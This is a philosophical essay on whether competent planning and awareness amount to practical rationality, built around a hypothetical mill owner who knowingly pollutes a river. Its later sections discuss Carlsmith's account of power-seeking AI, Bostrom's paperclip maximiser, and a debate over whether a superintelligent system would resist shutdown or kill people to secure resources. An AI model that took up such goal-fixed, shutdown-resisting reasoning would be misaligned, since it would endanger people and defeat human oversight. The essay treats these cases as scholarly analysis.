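# Strategic planning and rational agency: whether situational awareness and complex plans are enough

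## The question and its terms

Practical rationality is rationality in what a person intends and does, as opposed to what they believe. On almost any account, planning is central to it, since a rational person works out how to get what they want and then follows through. Philosophers disagree about how much else it requires, and in particular about whether someone is rational if they plan superbly and understand exactly what their plans do to others, but don't care about those effects.

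A hypothetical mill owner empties his dye vats into a river because treating the waste would take a tenth of his profits. He has read and believes a chemist's report that within five years the waste will foul the wells of the town downstream and kill all the fish in the river. He gives this harm no weight, but he thinks about the town often because it could sue him. He therefore discharges the waste during the spring floods, when the colour hardly shows, keeps the county's only good lawyer on retainer, and pays for a new school roof in the year he expects a petition. The plan works, and he is still rich when he dies in old age.

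The mill owner is an indifferent planner, meaning an agent that plans competently and knows how its actions affect other people or nature, but gives those effects no weight. The question is whether he is rational.

Most people would call the mill owner callous or selfish before they called him irrational. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody has "external" reasons, meaning reasons that hold whatever the person happens to be motivated by. Broome (2021), in *Rationality versus normativity*, quotes Williams as saying that a person who won't do as he should can be called "inconsiderate, or cruel, or selfish, or imprudent". Williams thought that a critic who puts great weight on external reasons seems to want to add that the man is irrational. Broome treats the passage as an example of a common mistake, confusing rationality with what people ought to do. If Broome is right, one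 can say that the mill owner ought to stop dumping and still leave open whether he is irrational.

The answer has consequences for morality. Way (2012) points out in *Rationality, instrumental* that if practical rationality is only a matter of choosing means well, it is apparently not always rational to be moral.

### Planning and awareness

Carlsmith (2021) gives a usable definition of planning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He says that a system engages in "agentic planning" if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. His paradigm case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and takes it, or who works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cuts it down. She uses her understanding of cause and effect to choose actions whose results rate highly by her own criteria.

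Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if it comes close enough to planning that we can predict its behaviour on that basis. He does not require any particular mental machinery, simple or long-term objectives, or the maximisation of expected utility (the probability-weighted value of outcomes). Thermostats and forest fires do not meet this standard, but AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, does. Writing an excellent business plan on request is not enough to qualify a language model, because a planner has to produce plans in order to choose actions that promote its own objectives.

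His second notion is "strategic awareness". A planner has it if its models of the world represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. A rough test is whether the agent could predict what would happen if it resisted being switched off, at least as well as a person would, and would use the same knowledge in its planning. AlphaGo fails this test because it models only the Go board. The mill owner clearly passes, since half of his planning concerns who could stop him and how. Neither definition specifies which objectives an agent should have.

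Strategic awareness is mostly about power. Situational awareness is a broader term from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines and complex systems. *Situational Awareness*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, credits the formal definition to a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley. The definition has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. The mill owner sees red water and floating fish, understands that his dye is killing the fish, and foresees the state of the wells in five years.

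In Endsley's field, situational awareness means an accurate picture of the conditions relevant to an operator's goals. A pilot can have excellent situational awareness without knowing how her engines affect the birds nesting under the flight path. Likewise, the mill owner could be fully aware of his situation while knowing nothing about the wells, as long as nobody was going to sue him over them. That definition is too narrow for a test of indifference, which needs an agent who knows about the effects he does not care about. Here, situational awareness has to mean an accurate grasp of one's circumstances, of oneself in them, and of what one's actions will bring about, whether or not these things bear on one's goals.

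### Instrumental, structural and substantive rationality

Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls it an important and presumably indispensable part of practical rationality. In Way's example, a person who decides to give up smoking but does nothing about it lacks instrumental rationality.

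In an example from Sergio Tenenbaum's *Rational Powers in Action II*, Mary prefers an apple to a pear, so she climbs an electric fence to get the apple and predictably loses her sense of taste. Wanting an apple is reasonable, and her intentions fit together because she intends both the end and a step that achieves it. Her mistake lies almost entirely in choosing a terrible way to get the apple.

Computer scientists have mostly used something close to the instrumental notion. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found no unified definition of a rational agent in their field, but one familiar version is an agent that acts to achieve the best outcome or best expected outcome. This definition doesn't specify whose good determines which outcome is best.

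Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's own beliefs, intentions and preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, and does not intend to get on it. Her failure is both structural and instrumental, as it is whenever an agent refuses a means she thinks necessary to her end. A man who intends to spend all of Saturday in Leeds and all of Saturday in Bristol, knowing that he cannot do both, fails only structurally. Either trip would be a sensible use of the day, and he has bought the right ticket for each, but he cannot coherently intend both.

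One can spot this sort of fault without any view about which ends are worth having. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate but also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief Ravi should drop, but they will agree that he can't sensibly keep both.

Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are, including reasons for and against having an end. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) describe Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. Counting them gives her no great pleasure, serves no other worthwhile purpose, and keeps her from better things. Even if she counts methodically, so that her means suit her end, and her attitudes cohere, it seems natural to call her irrational, because she has no good reason to count grass.

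Fogal and Worsnip then change the story so that Talia can't be bothered to keep track of the number, though she knows she must to finish. She now seems irrational in a second way. This second fault must be a clash between what she intends and what she is willing to do about it, because a pointless project gives her no good reason to keep track that she could be ignoring. This is their best evidence that structural and substantive irrationality are distinct.

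Philosophers had another motive for separating the two. In a case that the encyclopedia adapts from Stephen Darwall's 1983 book *Impartial Reason*, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible, believes that this means using a cleaver, and does not intend to use a cleaver. Something is wrong with this combination of attitudes. If the problem were that Jo is neglecting a strong reason to use the cleaver, then anyone could give himself strong reasons to commit murder just by deciding to do it. Darwall's answer was that Jo violates a requirement of coherence, and that nothing follows about what Jo has reason to do. Likewise, the fact that dumping fits the mill owner's other intentions does not show that he has good reason to dump.

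### Three claims about planning

The claim that planning and awareness are enough for rationality can mean several things, and an argument for one of them may not support the others.

The most modest reading, the capacity claim, is that planning and awareness are enough to make something an agent that can be called rational or irrational at all. This fits the oldest sense of "rational". John Broome notes in *Reasons and rationality* that the Oxford English Dictionary first records the word in 1398, and that for about two centuries it meant only "having the faculty of reason". Hooker draws the same distinction in modern terms in *Rationality, reasons, and rules*. A being has rationality if it possesses certain capacities and is rational if it exercises them correctly, so it can have rationality and still be irrational. Mary on her fence and the mill owner both have rationality in this sense.

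It is less clear that they have the faculty of reason because they plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes practical reasoning as an attempt to weigh the considerations for and against different courses of action. AlphaGo plans, by Carlsmith's definition, but it cannot consider whether the game is worth playing. Perhaps the faculty of reason includes reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise considerations for and against an action and to act accordingly. In that case a system might plan without having the faculty, and the mill owner would have it because he can weigh reasons, however well or badly he schemes. The example of AlphaGo shows that the capacity claim needs an argument, but it does not refute the claim, since AlphaGo also lacks awareness of anything beyond the board.

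According to the coherence claim, planning and awareness suffice for structural rationality. Long-term planning does take some coherence, since a man with badly tangled intentions will not get far with a five-year plan. But Carlsmith does not require a planner to plan in all circumstances or to keep the same objectives across them, so an agent could meet his definition and still be incoherent in places. Even steady planning, whose norms the philosopher Michael Bratman has worked out, may not prevent one kind of incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality notes that it seems incoherent to refuse to intend what one believes one ought to intend. Suppose that the mill owner puts down the chemist's report, concludes that he ought to stop, and carries on. He handles the town as skilfully as before and predicts the damage just as well, but he is now structurally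 irrational. The original mill owner was not irrational in this way, because he never concluded that he ought to stop.

The full claim is that planning and awareness suffice for everything practical rationality requires. The original mill owner is the hard case for this claim because he has the capacity, his attitudes cohere, and the only remaining complaint is about his indifference. Whether philosophers accept this complaint depends on where they think reasons come from. The encyclopedia contrasts desire-based and value-based theories. On a desire-based theory, an agent ought to do whatever would best satisfy his strongest present desires taken as a whole, so a man who wants profit above all, and can get it safely by dumping, ought to dump. On a value-based theory, the ends he has reason to pursue depend on what is worth pursuing independently of his desires, so he presumably ought not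 to dump.

Some philosophers would say that this disagreement does not settle whether the mill owner is rational. T. M. Scanlon and Broome, among others, use the word "rational" only for coherence. They accept that people have reasons they ought to heed, but deny that ignoring those reasons is in itself irrational. On their usage, the full claim reduces to the coherence claim, and the mill owner counts as rational, though calling him so means rather little. Fogal and Worsnip object that ordinary usage is wider. People call a flat-earther irrational without first checking whether his beliefs contradict one another, and they mean that he lacks adequate reasons for them. That seems right about belief, but it does not yet show that the suffering of strangers is the sort of reason a rational agent must heed, which the case against the mill owner requires.

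### Three kinds of disregard

Callous planners differ in why they go wrong, if they do, and most of them are no test of the full claim.

Ignorant disregard is the case in which the mill owner has no idea where his dye goes. Because this is a gap in awareness, a defender of the full claim can agree that something is missing. Whether the ignorance is also irrational depends on his evidence. Fogal and Worsnip illustrate this with two versions of a case from Williams, in which a drinker mistakes petrol for gin and tonic. In one version, a barman has served the drink, and it looks and smells as it should. In the other, the glass is sitting in a car mechanic's garage and the contents smell of petrol. Both drinkers are coherent, but only the one in the garage is irrational. Fogal and Worsnip conclude that substantive rationality is most plausibly a matter of responding to the reasons that one's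 evidence supports. By this standard, the mill owner's ignorance is not irrational if his dye leaves no trace, but it is if he steps over dead fish every morning and still thinks the river is clean.

In a different case, the mill owner's disregard is self-defeating. He knows about the wells, and his weavers drink from them. When the water turns bad, they will fall sick or move away, and his looms will stand idle. If he wants profit and still leaves the wells out of his calculations, he is planning badly by every available account of rationality. But he can easily fix the plan without caring more about the townspeople, by housing the weavers upstream and leaving everyone else to drink water polluted with dye.

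The remaining kind of disregard is that of the mill owner as first described, who knows all the facts and loses nothing by ignoring them. On a purely instrumental account he is rational, since his means suit his ends. He can be irrational only if some reasons don't come from his own ends, and even then he might not be. Someone could believe in substantive rationality and hold that only a person's own welfare gives him reasons, in which case Talia is irrational and the mill owner is not. To show that the mill owner is irrational, one has to show that the ruin of the town or the river counts against his plan whether or not he minds it.

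Real cases are seldom so simple, because callous people make enemies and lose friends. An instrumentalist can always argue that disregard for others which seems harmless to the callous themselves will prove self-defeating in the long run. Where that is true, the mill owner has a reason to mend his ways, but the reason is his own comfort, and it disappears if he is careful enough or if his victims, like the fish, cannot retaliate. Similarly, a finding that callous people also manage their own affairs badly concerns only self-defeating disregard, so it gives the careful mill owner no reason to change. Philosophers in the tradition named after David Hume think that reason does not require him to.

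## The argument that good planning is all of practical rationality

The Humean case for the mill owner is short. It has four steps.

1. People use reason to find out facts, including facts about which actions lead to which results.
2. They do not use it to arrive at their ultimate ends, the things they want for their own sake. Those come from desire.
3. A desire is open to rational criticism only if it rests on a false belief or conflicts with the person's other desires.
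4. So a person who has the facts right, whose desires fit together, and who takes suitable means to his ends is fully rational, whatever his ends are.

The mill owner easily counts as rational by this argument, because he believes the chemist's report, his wish for profit doesn't conflict with anything else he wants, and his plan works. If the argument is sound, good planning is all there is to practical rationality, and people who object to what he does to the river can't call it irrational.

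Nobody disputes that people use reason to find facts and means. The claim that ends come from desire is more doubtful, but it matters less than it seems to, because where an attitude comes from does not settle whether it can be criticised. The same is true of most beliefs people get from sight, which they don't reason their way to. A man who looks at a straight stick half under water may find himself believing that it is bent, but he would be wrong to go on believing it after running his hand along it. Someone could likewise grant that the mill owner's greed simply came over him and still call it unreasonable. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3, which limits rational criticism of desires to false beliefs and internal conflicts.

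Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in his 1983 book *Reason in Human Affairs* that reason is "wholly instrumental". In his view, we can use reason to work out how to reach our goals, but not what those goals should be. He compared it to a gun for hire that can serve good goals or bad ones. This passage states the view without arguing for it, but Hume did offer an argument.

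### Hume's scratched finger

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, published in 1739 and 1740, Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger." He said the same of choosing his own total ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness, and of preferring what he admitted was the lesser good for himself. So Hume was not recommending selfishness. On his view, the mill owner's choices are equally consistent with reason as those of someone who sacrifices himself for a stranger's minor comfort or knowingly gives up his own happiness.

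According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality, Hume held this because he took reason to be the discovery of truth and falsehood. Beliefs represent the world, so they can be true or false, and people can hold them reasonably or unreasonably. Desires, intentions and actions do not represent anything. A wish to go to Yorkshire cannot be inaccurate in the way a map of Yorkshire can, so Hume concluded that such a wish cannot be contrary to reason.

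This argument proves more than a defender of the mill owner should want. If desires can't be criticised because they don't represent the world, then neither can intentions, including the intention to use hopeless means. Hume accepted this consequence. In the encyclopedia's example, a driver who wants to reach Memphis wrongly believes that a certain highway goes there, and so intends to stay on it. Hume would fault the driver's belief but not his intention. Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard, among others, have therefore read Hume as a sceptic about all practical reason, though Kieran Setiya has objected to that reading. If they are right, Hume thought that there are no requirements of practical reason for the mill owner to meet, and that his careful scheming is no more rational than a bungler's.

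That is hard to accept. John Broome imagines a man who knows his hotel is on fire and that his only escape is through the open window. The man intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He is plainly irrational, though none of his beliefs is false. Rage, grief and depression can also stop people from taking steps they know they need to take. The driver on the wrong highway, by contrast, has a false belief, but he is not irrational if he has good evidence for it.

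A defender of the full claim therefore has to disagree with Hume. She has to say that the man on the windowsill is irrational, which means that an intention can be contrary to reason even though it doesn't represent anything. She then can't exempt ultimate desires from rational criticism just because they don't represent anything, and would need another reason to exempt them.

She departs from Hume on another point. Hume saw nothing unreasonable in preferring what one acknowledges to be one's lesser good, so he would not have accepted that a desire is irrational because it conflicts with other desires. That idea belongs to the modern desire-based theory, which leaves more room for criticism than people often suppose. A smoker may want health above all but intend, out of habit, to light a cigarette. His intention to strike a match fits his intention to smoke, yet on a desire-based theory he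 ought not to do either. Critics can fault many ends in this way, but not the mill owner's, because profit is what he wants most.

### Expected utility

Economists and decision theorists have made the instrumental view precise, and their work can look like the missing support for it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, summarise the classical theory. A rational agent considers the possible outcomes of each option, assigns each outcome a utility, multiplies that utility by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results:

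EU(option) = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

The agent then picks the option with the highest total. Müller and Cannon stress that this is a theory of how people should decide, since they often decide otherwise.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s where the utilities could come from. They considered a person's preferences among gambles, and laid down four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
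- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that offers some chance of A, and otherwise C, to a gamble that offers the same chance of B, and otherwise C.

They proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all four, one can assign utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit. "Utility" here means how strongly she prefers some outcomes to others, whatever her reasons, not how much pleasure or money they bring her.

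The mill owner's decision shows how little this restricts what a person may want. Suppose he makes £9,000 a year if he treats his waste and £10,000 if he dumps it, but only £2,000 if he dumps it and the town sues. He cares only about profit, so his utilities are 9, 10 and 2. If the chance of a lawsuit is 20%, dumping has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, which is less than 9, so he treats the waste. If the lawyer and the school roof bring the chance down to 5%, the expected utility of dumping rises to 9.6, so he dumps it.

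Suppose he has two rivals who face the same facts and the same 5% risk. One is a kind owner who minds a polluted river as much as losing £5,000. The other is a spiteful owner who hates the town and would give up £3,000 to see its river ruined.

| | Mill owner | Kind owner | Spiteful owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the waste | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Dump, no lawsuit | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| Dump, lawsuit | 2 | −3 | 5 |
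| Expected utility of dumping | 9.6 | 4.6 | 12.6 |

The kind owner treats the waste and the other two dump it. All three satisfy the axioms, because each ranks every gamble by its expected utility.

A fourth owner loves the river but violates the axioms. She prefers treating the waste to dumping it, for the sake of the fish. She prefers dumping it to closing the mill, for the sake of her weavers. And she prefers closing the mill to treating the waste, because treatment is too expensive. Her preferences run in a circle, which transitivity rules out. If she would pay £10 for each change to something she prefers, three changes will cost her £30 and leave her where she started. She is irrational by the standard of the axioms, while the spiteful owner is not, because the axioms restrict the pattern of a person's preferences and not their content.

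Rationality may still place limits on content even though the axioms don't, unless the axioms are all there is to rationality, which is the point in dispute. Probability theory has the same limitation. The probabilities a flat-earther assigns to his beliefs can all add up as they should, but nobody infers from this that his belief in a flat earth is reasonable.

The axioms also do not require an agent's ends to stay the same. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher O. B. Vassend, who points out that the formal theory allows an agent to revise its utilities without changing its probabilities. He is puzzled that writers on the subject have neglected this possibility. The mill owner could satisfy every axiom today, decide over the winter that he had been wrong about the river, and satisfy every axiom again in the spring with different utilities.

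### The rule that no desire supplies

Suppose the mill owner intends to empty his vats tonight, knows that he must get up and open the sluice to do it, and stays in bed. He has made no mistake of fact. A Humean less radical than Hume will say that he is irrational because he has broken the rule that you should take the means to your ends. Korsgaard objected in a 1997 essay that this rule needs explaining as much as any moral rule does. If everything a person ought to do depends on his desires, some desire should explain this rule too.

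No desire can make the mill owner act on his ends. If he also desires to take the means to his ends, he has one more end, and the way to achieve it is to get up and open the sluice, but he still stays in bed. His problem was that he did not act on the ends he had, so adding another does not help.

The encyclopedia traces this pattern of argument to a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles adds a further premise, that if the premises are true then the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts that too, but still doesn't accept the conclusion. Achilles could keep adding premises forever without success, because the tortoise lacks the willingness to draw the inference.

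Korsgaard herself explains the rule as part of having an end at all. To will an end, rather than merely wish for it, is to commit oneself to bringing it about, so the man in bed has failed to keep a commitment he made himself. She adds that a person who wills an end must think it good in some way and think there is a reason to pursue it. This would be awkward for the Humean, because if nobody can have an end without judging it worth pursuing, then every planner has already made a judgement about ends, and someone can ask whether it is correct.

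But people seem to pursue ends in which they see nothing good. A man may set out to get drunk while thinking it a thoroughly bad idea, and if he forgets to buy gin, he has still bungled his plan. Korsgaard's account leaves it unclear why the rule applies to him. She also argues that someone who always let idleness or timidity divert him would never really will anything, and so would not exist as an agent. That may be true of someone who always gives in, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with giving in once and spending a night in bed.

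Even if Korsgaard is right about willing, this part of her argument counts little against the mill owner. He thinks that his profits are good and that he has reason to pursue them, but taking means to ends does not require him to think the same about other people's wells.

James Dreier, in a 2001 paper, offers the Humean a way to accept the instrumental rule without accepting others. He agrees that the rule is not just another desire, and thinks it has a special status because we could not give a reason to someone who refused to move from ends to means, just as Achilles could not give the tortoise a reason to believe anything. If you tell such a person that the house is on fire and that he wants to live, he will agree and stay where he is. One has to accept the instrumental rule to be open to reasons at all, but one does not have to accept a rule about sparing other people's wells. Dreier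 concludes that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones.

It is plausible that a person must be disposed to take the means to his ends in order to act on reasons, but it does not follow that all his reasons are about means. Someone who, like the tortoise, never drew inferences could not be persuaded by argument, but the reasons to believe that it is raining include the wet street as well as the rules of inference. Dreier has shown what a person needs in order to use reasons, but this does not settle which reasons there are.

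In a 2009 book, Korsgaard also turns the regress against those of Hume's opponents who say that the instrumental rule is simply a fact about what we ought to do. A sceptic can ask why he should apply that fact to his conduct, and citing a further fact will satisfy him no better than citing a further desire. Defenders reply that the sceptic has not understood such facts, since a fact about what one ought to do just is a fact that calls for action. If this reply works for the instrumental rule, it should also work for moral rules, provided that there are any.

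The Humean therefore loses an easy way of dismissing morality. She can't reject a requirement to spare the wells on the ground that no requirement binds people independently of their desires, because the rule about means does. But admitting one such requirement does not show that there is another.

The instrumental rule also gives the mill owner no reason to dump his waste, just as it gave Jo no reason to use the cleaver. On a common reading, a person can satisfy the rule either by taking the necessary steps or by giving up the end. A poisoner who changes his mind and pours his poison down the sink is coherent, and so is a mill owner who decides to treat his waste after all.

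The Humean also needs the desire-based theory to show that dumping is what he has most reason to do. The encyclopedia makes the related point that if the only true principle were that reasons for ends are also reasons for means, there might be no reasons for ends, and so none to pass on to means. The principle that desires give reasons is a view about which ends count. It may be correct, but it doesn't follow from the importance of choosing means well.

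### The paperclip maximiser

The same dispute appears in writing about AI, a field that adopted the instrumental notion of rationality almost unchanged. In a student thesis, *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, Guan notes that by 2022 some 1,500 schools used the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which the notion is central. Guan objects that good results can come without intelligence, as when a man makes a fortune because house prices in his neighbourhood happen to rise. This is a fair objection to judging agents by their results alone, but it doesn't apply to an agent that foresaw the rise and bought houses there.

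Bostrom's (2012) orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will*, is the best-known modern version of the view that planning is separate from ends. The thesis is that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. An AI's only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible. In the story that grew out of the last example, a superhumanly intelligent AI turns the whole world into paperclips. It does the same to people, without hostility, because it can use them as material.

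The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom says that Hume's psychology would support the thesis but that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Even if he was wrong, and the belief that something is good can move an agent by itself, an extremely intelligent agent might have other desires strong enough to override that belief, or might never acquire it. It might even have a mind so alien that it contained nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

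Bostrom does not claim that the paperclip maximiser proves rationality is neutral about ends, though readers sometimes take it that way. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and he points out that some philosophers mean more than this by "rationality". Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't mind any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Bostrom leaves open whether this man is irrational and claims only that he need not be unintelligent. He even allows that there may be moral facts that any fully rational agent would understand and act on. In that case, an AI could plan flawlessly but lack whatever faculty it takes to understand them. So the orthogonality thesis could be true even if good planning is not all of practical rationality. The thesis implies that indifferent planners are possible, which the example of the mill owner already showed.

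### Reflecting on goals

Müller and Cannon think the argument that AI could wipe out humanity fails when it relies on the orthogonality thesis. They reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI that escapes human control needs general intelligence, the kind people have but more of it, while the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to a given goal. The argument is invalid if the word changes meaning, and if it doesn't, they argue, at least one premise is false.

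Müller and Cannon's case depends on the claim that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. An adult who plays chess with a small child, for example, can see that winning isn't the point, and may let the child win. They discuss a chess computer, imagined by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, with the single goal of playing as well as possible. It works out that it will play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and that killing everyone would be the safest way to get them. An ordinary chess program has no information about electricity or people, so to become dangerous, the machine has to consider the world beyond the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this would not also consider whether playing better chess is worth killing everyone.

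Müller and Cannon make the same complaint about an imaginary super-AlphaGo. People who fear such a system suppose it could think that it can't win at Go if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Yet they apparently suppose it could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts but not the third.

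Their comparison between a foot soldier and a general is weaker. They say a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while a general keeps rethinking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But the general still wants to win the war. She has revised a subordinate goal for the sake of a higher one, as a paperclip maximiser would routinely do.

The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the original argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He grants that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, and might sometimes do so, but denies that it would often change the goal as a result. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and while it is deliberating, its standard is still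 the number of paperclips. It therefore chooses the goal that would lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always the one it already has.

There are odd exceptions, in which an agent changes its goals because doing so serves the goals it already has. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and makes it an offer. If the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. The maximiser accepts for the sake of the paperclips. Bostrom had already listed similar cases, such as an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it.

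Häggström also rejects the claim that super-AlphaGo can't have certain thoughts. He says it can entertain the thought that killing everyone has negative utility, but will not accept it. For an agent whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the thought is false, and intelligent agents avoid false conclusions.

Häggström has the stronger argument on whether a dangerous AI with a fixed and terrible goal is possible. Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes revise their goals after reflection. This doesn't show that every intelligent agent must do so, and the argument for risk requires only that some might not.

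Häggström's reply is much less useful on whether such an agent is fully rational. He assumes that an agent can judge a proposed goal only by the goal it already has. This assumption is close to the Humean view that a person's ends can be criticised only in light of their other desires, so it can't be evidence for that view. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a superintelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips, Häggström answered that a machine which switched goals for that reason would never have been a true paperclip maximiser. He concedes that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that such a fixed final goal is possible.

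He also says that for his argument to fail, there would have to be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and any such agent that learned them would have to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds.

His remarks about people are less persuasive. He suggests that our habit of questioning our goals may be a symptom of confusion about what we want, and that a paperclip maximiser is merely steadfast. His closest human equivalent is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. Most people, including many addicts, would consider that an example of damaged rationality.

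Müller and Cannon are right that people use reason to ask whether a goal is worth having, and an agent that could not do this would lack an ability we value. But the ability to ask does not guarantee any particular answer. The mill owner could spend a whole Sunday wondering whether money is worth a dead river and go back to work on Monday with his mind unchanged. To show that he is irrational, one would have to show that he got the answer wrong.

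A better definition of intelligence will not settle this. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that "intelligence" both describes and evaluates, as "health" does, so anyone who defines it is partly deciding which abilities are worth having. If so, people who disagree about whether "intelligence" includes reflection on goals may still agree about everything the paperclip maximiser can and cannot do.

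### Planning and values in recent work

Francis Heylighen, a Belgian systems theorist, denies in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that intelligence and values are separate in language models. He starts from the problem of choosing among too many possibilities. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible 500-word answers, and no computer could ever evaluate them all. An agent in the real world faces even more possible courses of action, so it must ignore almost all of them, which requires a sense of what is relevant. Heylighen thinks this sense is already a matter of values. Living things acquired their values by evolution, and language models pick up theirs from human writing, along with their knowledge.

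He therefore expects a language model to leave out monstrous options without having to consider them. If someone asks it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will draw on what people have written about wire and machinery, and he puts the probability that it will propose human flesh as a raw material at zero. He also thinks that a machine that subordinated everything to one goal would be overwhelmed by possibilities, because it would have to list everything that could get in its way, from termites to sunspots, and find the best response to each.

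This is a reasonable challenge to the idea of a planner that calculates everything from one formula, but it does less to show that a planner must care about anyone. A sense of relevance need not be a moral sense. The mill owner is excellent at noticing floods, lawyers and petitions that affect his plans, but he ignores the fish. Heylighen's claim that human texts are very unlikely to contain plans for murder or theft is also questionable, since crime novels and court reports are full of them. Even if he is right about language models, he has described how one kind of system acquires its values, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible for minds in general.

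In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) comes close to defining rationality as planning when she describes it as the capacity of agents to think and to plan their behaviour in advance. Many animals are rational in this sense, since they pursue aims such as food and safety. She treats reasons-responsiveness as the more specific capacity to think and plan explicitly in terms of reasons. An agent has a weak form of this capacity if, in at least some other situation, it could recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would then act on it.

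Her definition makes the capacity claim true more or less by stipulation, and the mill owner certainly counts as rational under it. It doesn't support the full claim, because someone can have a capacity to plan and use it badly. The mill owner also meets the weak form of reasons-responsiveness, since he would stop dumping at once if the town hired a better lawyer.

Sekatskaya also considers the possibility that there are objective moral truths. If there are, she thinks there is a decent chance, though not a certainty, that humans and AI systems would converge on them, as they would on a mathematical proof. But she points out that recognising an obligation does not force anyone to fulfil it. People break moral rules all the time, which they cannot do with physical laws. An AI could thus discover that it ought to leave the wells alone and poison them anyway. It would then be incoherent, as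 the mill owner would be if he concluded that he ought to stop but carried on. An AI that never looked into whether it ought to poison the wells could do so and remain coherent.

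## What planning itself requires of an agent

Expected utility theory deals with a single choice among options, but the mill owner's scheme runs for decades. In January he decides to empty his vats during the spring floods. From then on his actions have to fit this decision, although he could reconsider it at any time. How much structural rationality planning requires depends on what he has to do to keep the plan going until the river rises.

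Michael Bratman, an American philosopher, has worked on planning since the 1980s. He started from the fact that people have limited time and attention, so they can't constantly reconsider everything. In a review of Bratman's 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram gives the example of Timna, who plans to spend the next couple of hours studying for an exam. Because she has a plan, she doesn't need to think about films, the gym, or picking up a shift at the restaurant where she used to work.

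### Partial plans

Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), describes a man who plans to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan settles whether he is going, so he can stop thinking about that. He now has to work out how to get there, so he looks for an airline ticket. The plan also filters his options, since he no longer considers a ticket to Paris for the same days. He hasn't decided how to get from the airport to his sister's house, because he trusts himself to work this out in time and may know more by then. Bratman calls such a plan partial and thinks human plans typically are.

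Bratman (2008) points out in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* that desires and beliefs don't work like intentions. Someone can want to be in Boston and in Paris on the same weekend without any fault, and wanting to go does not commit her to looking up flights. An awkward man may believe that he will offend somebody at a party, but he has to find a way of doing it only if he intends to.

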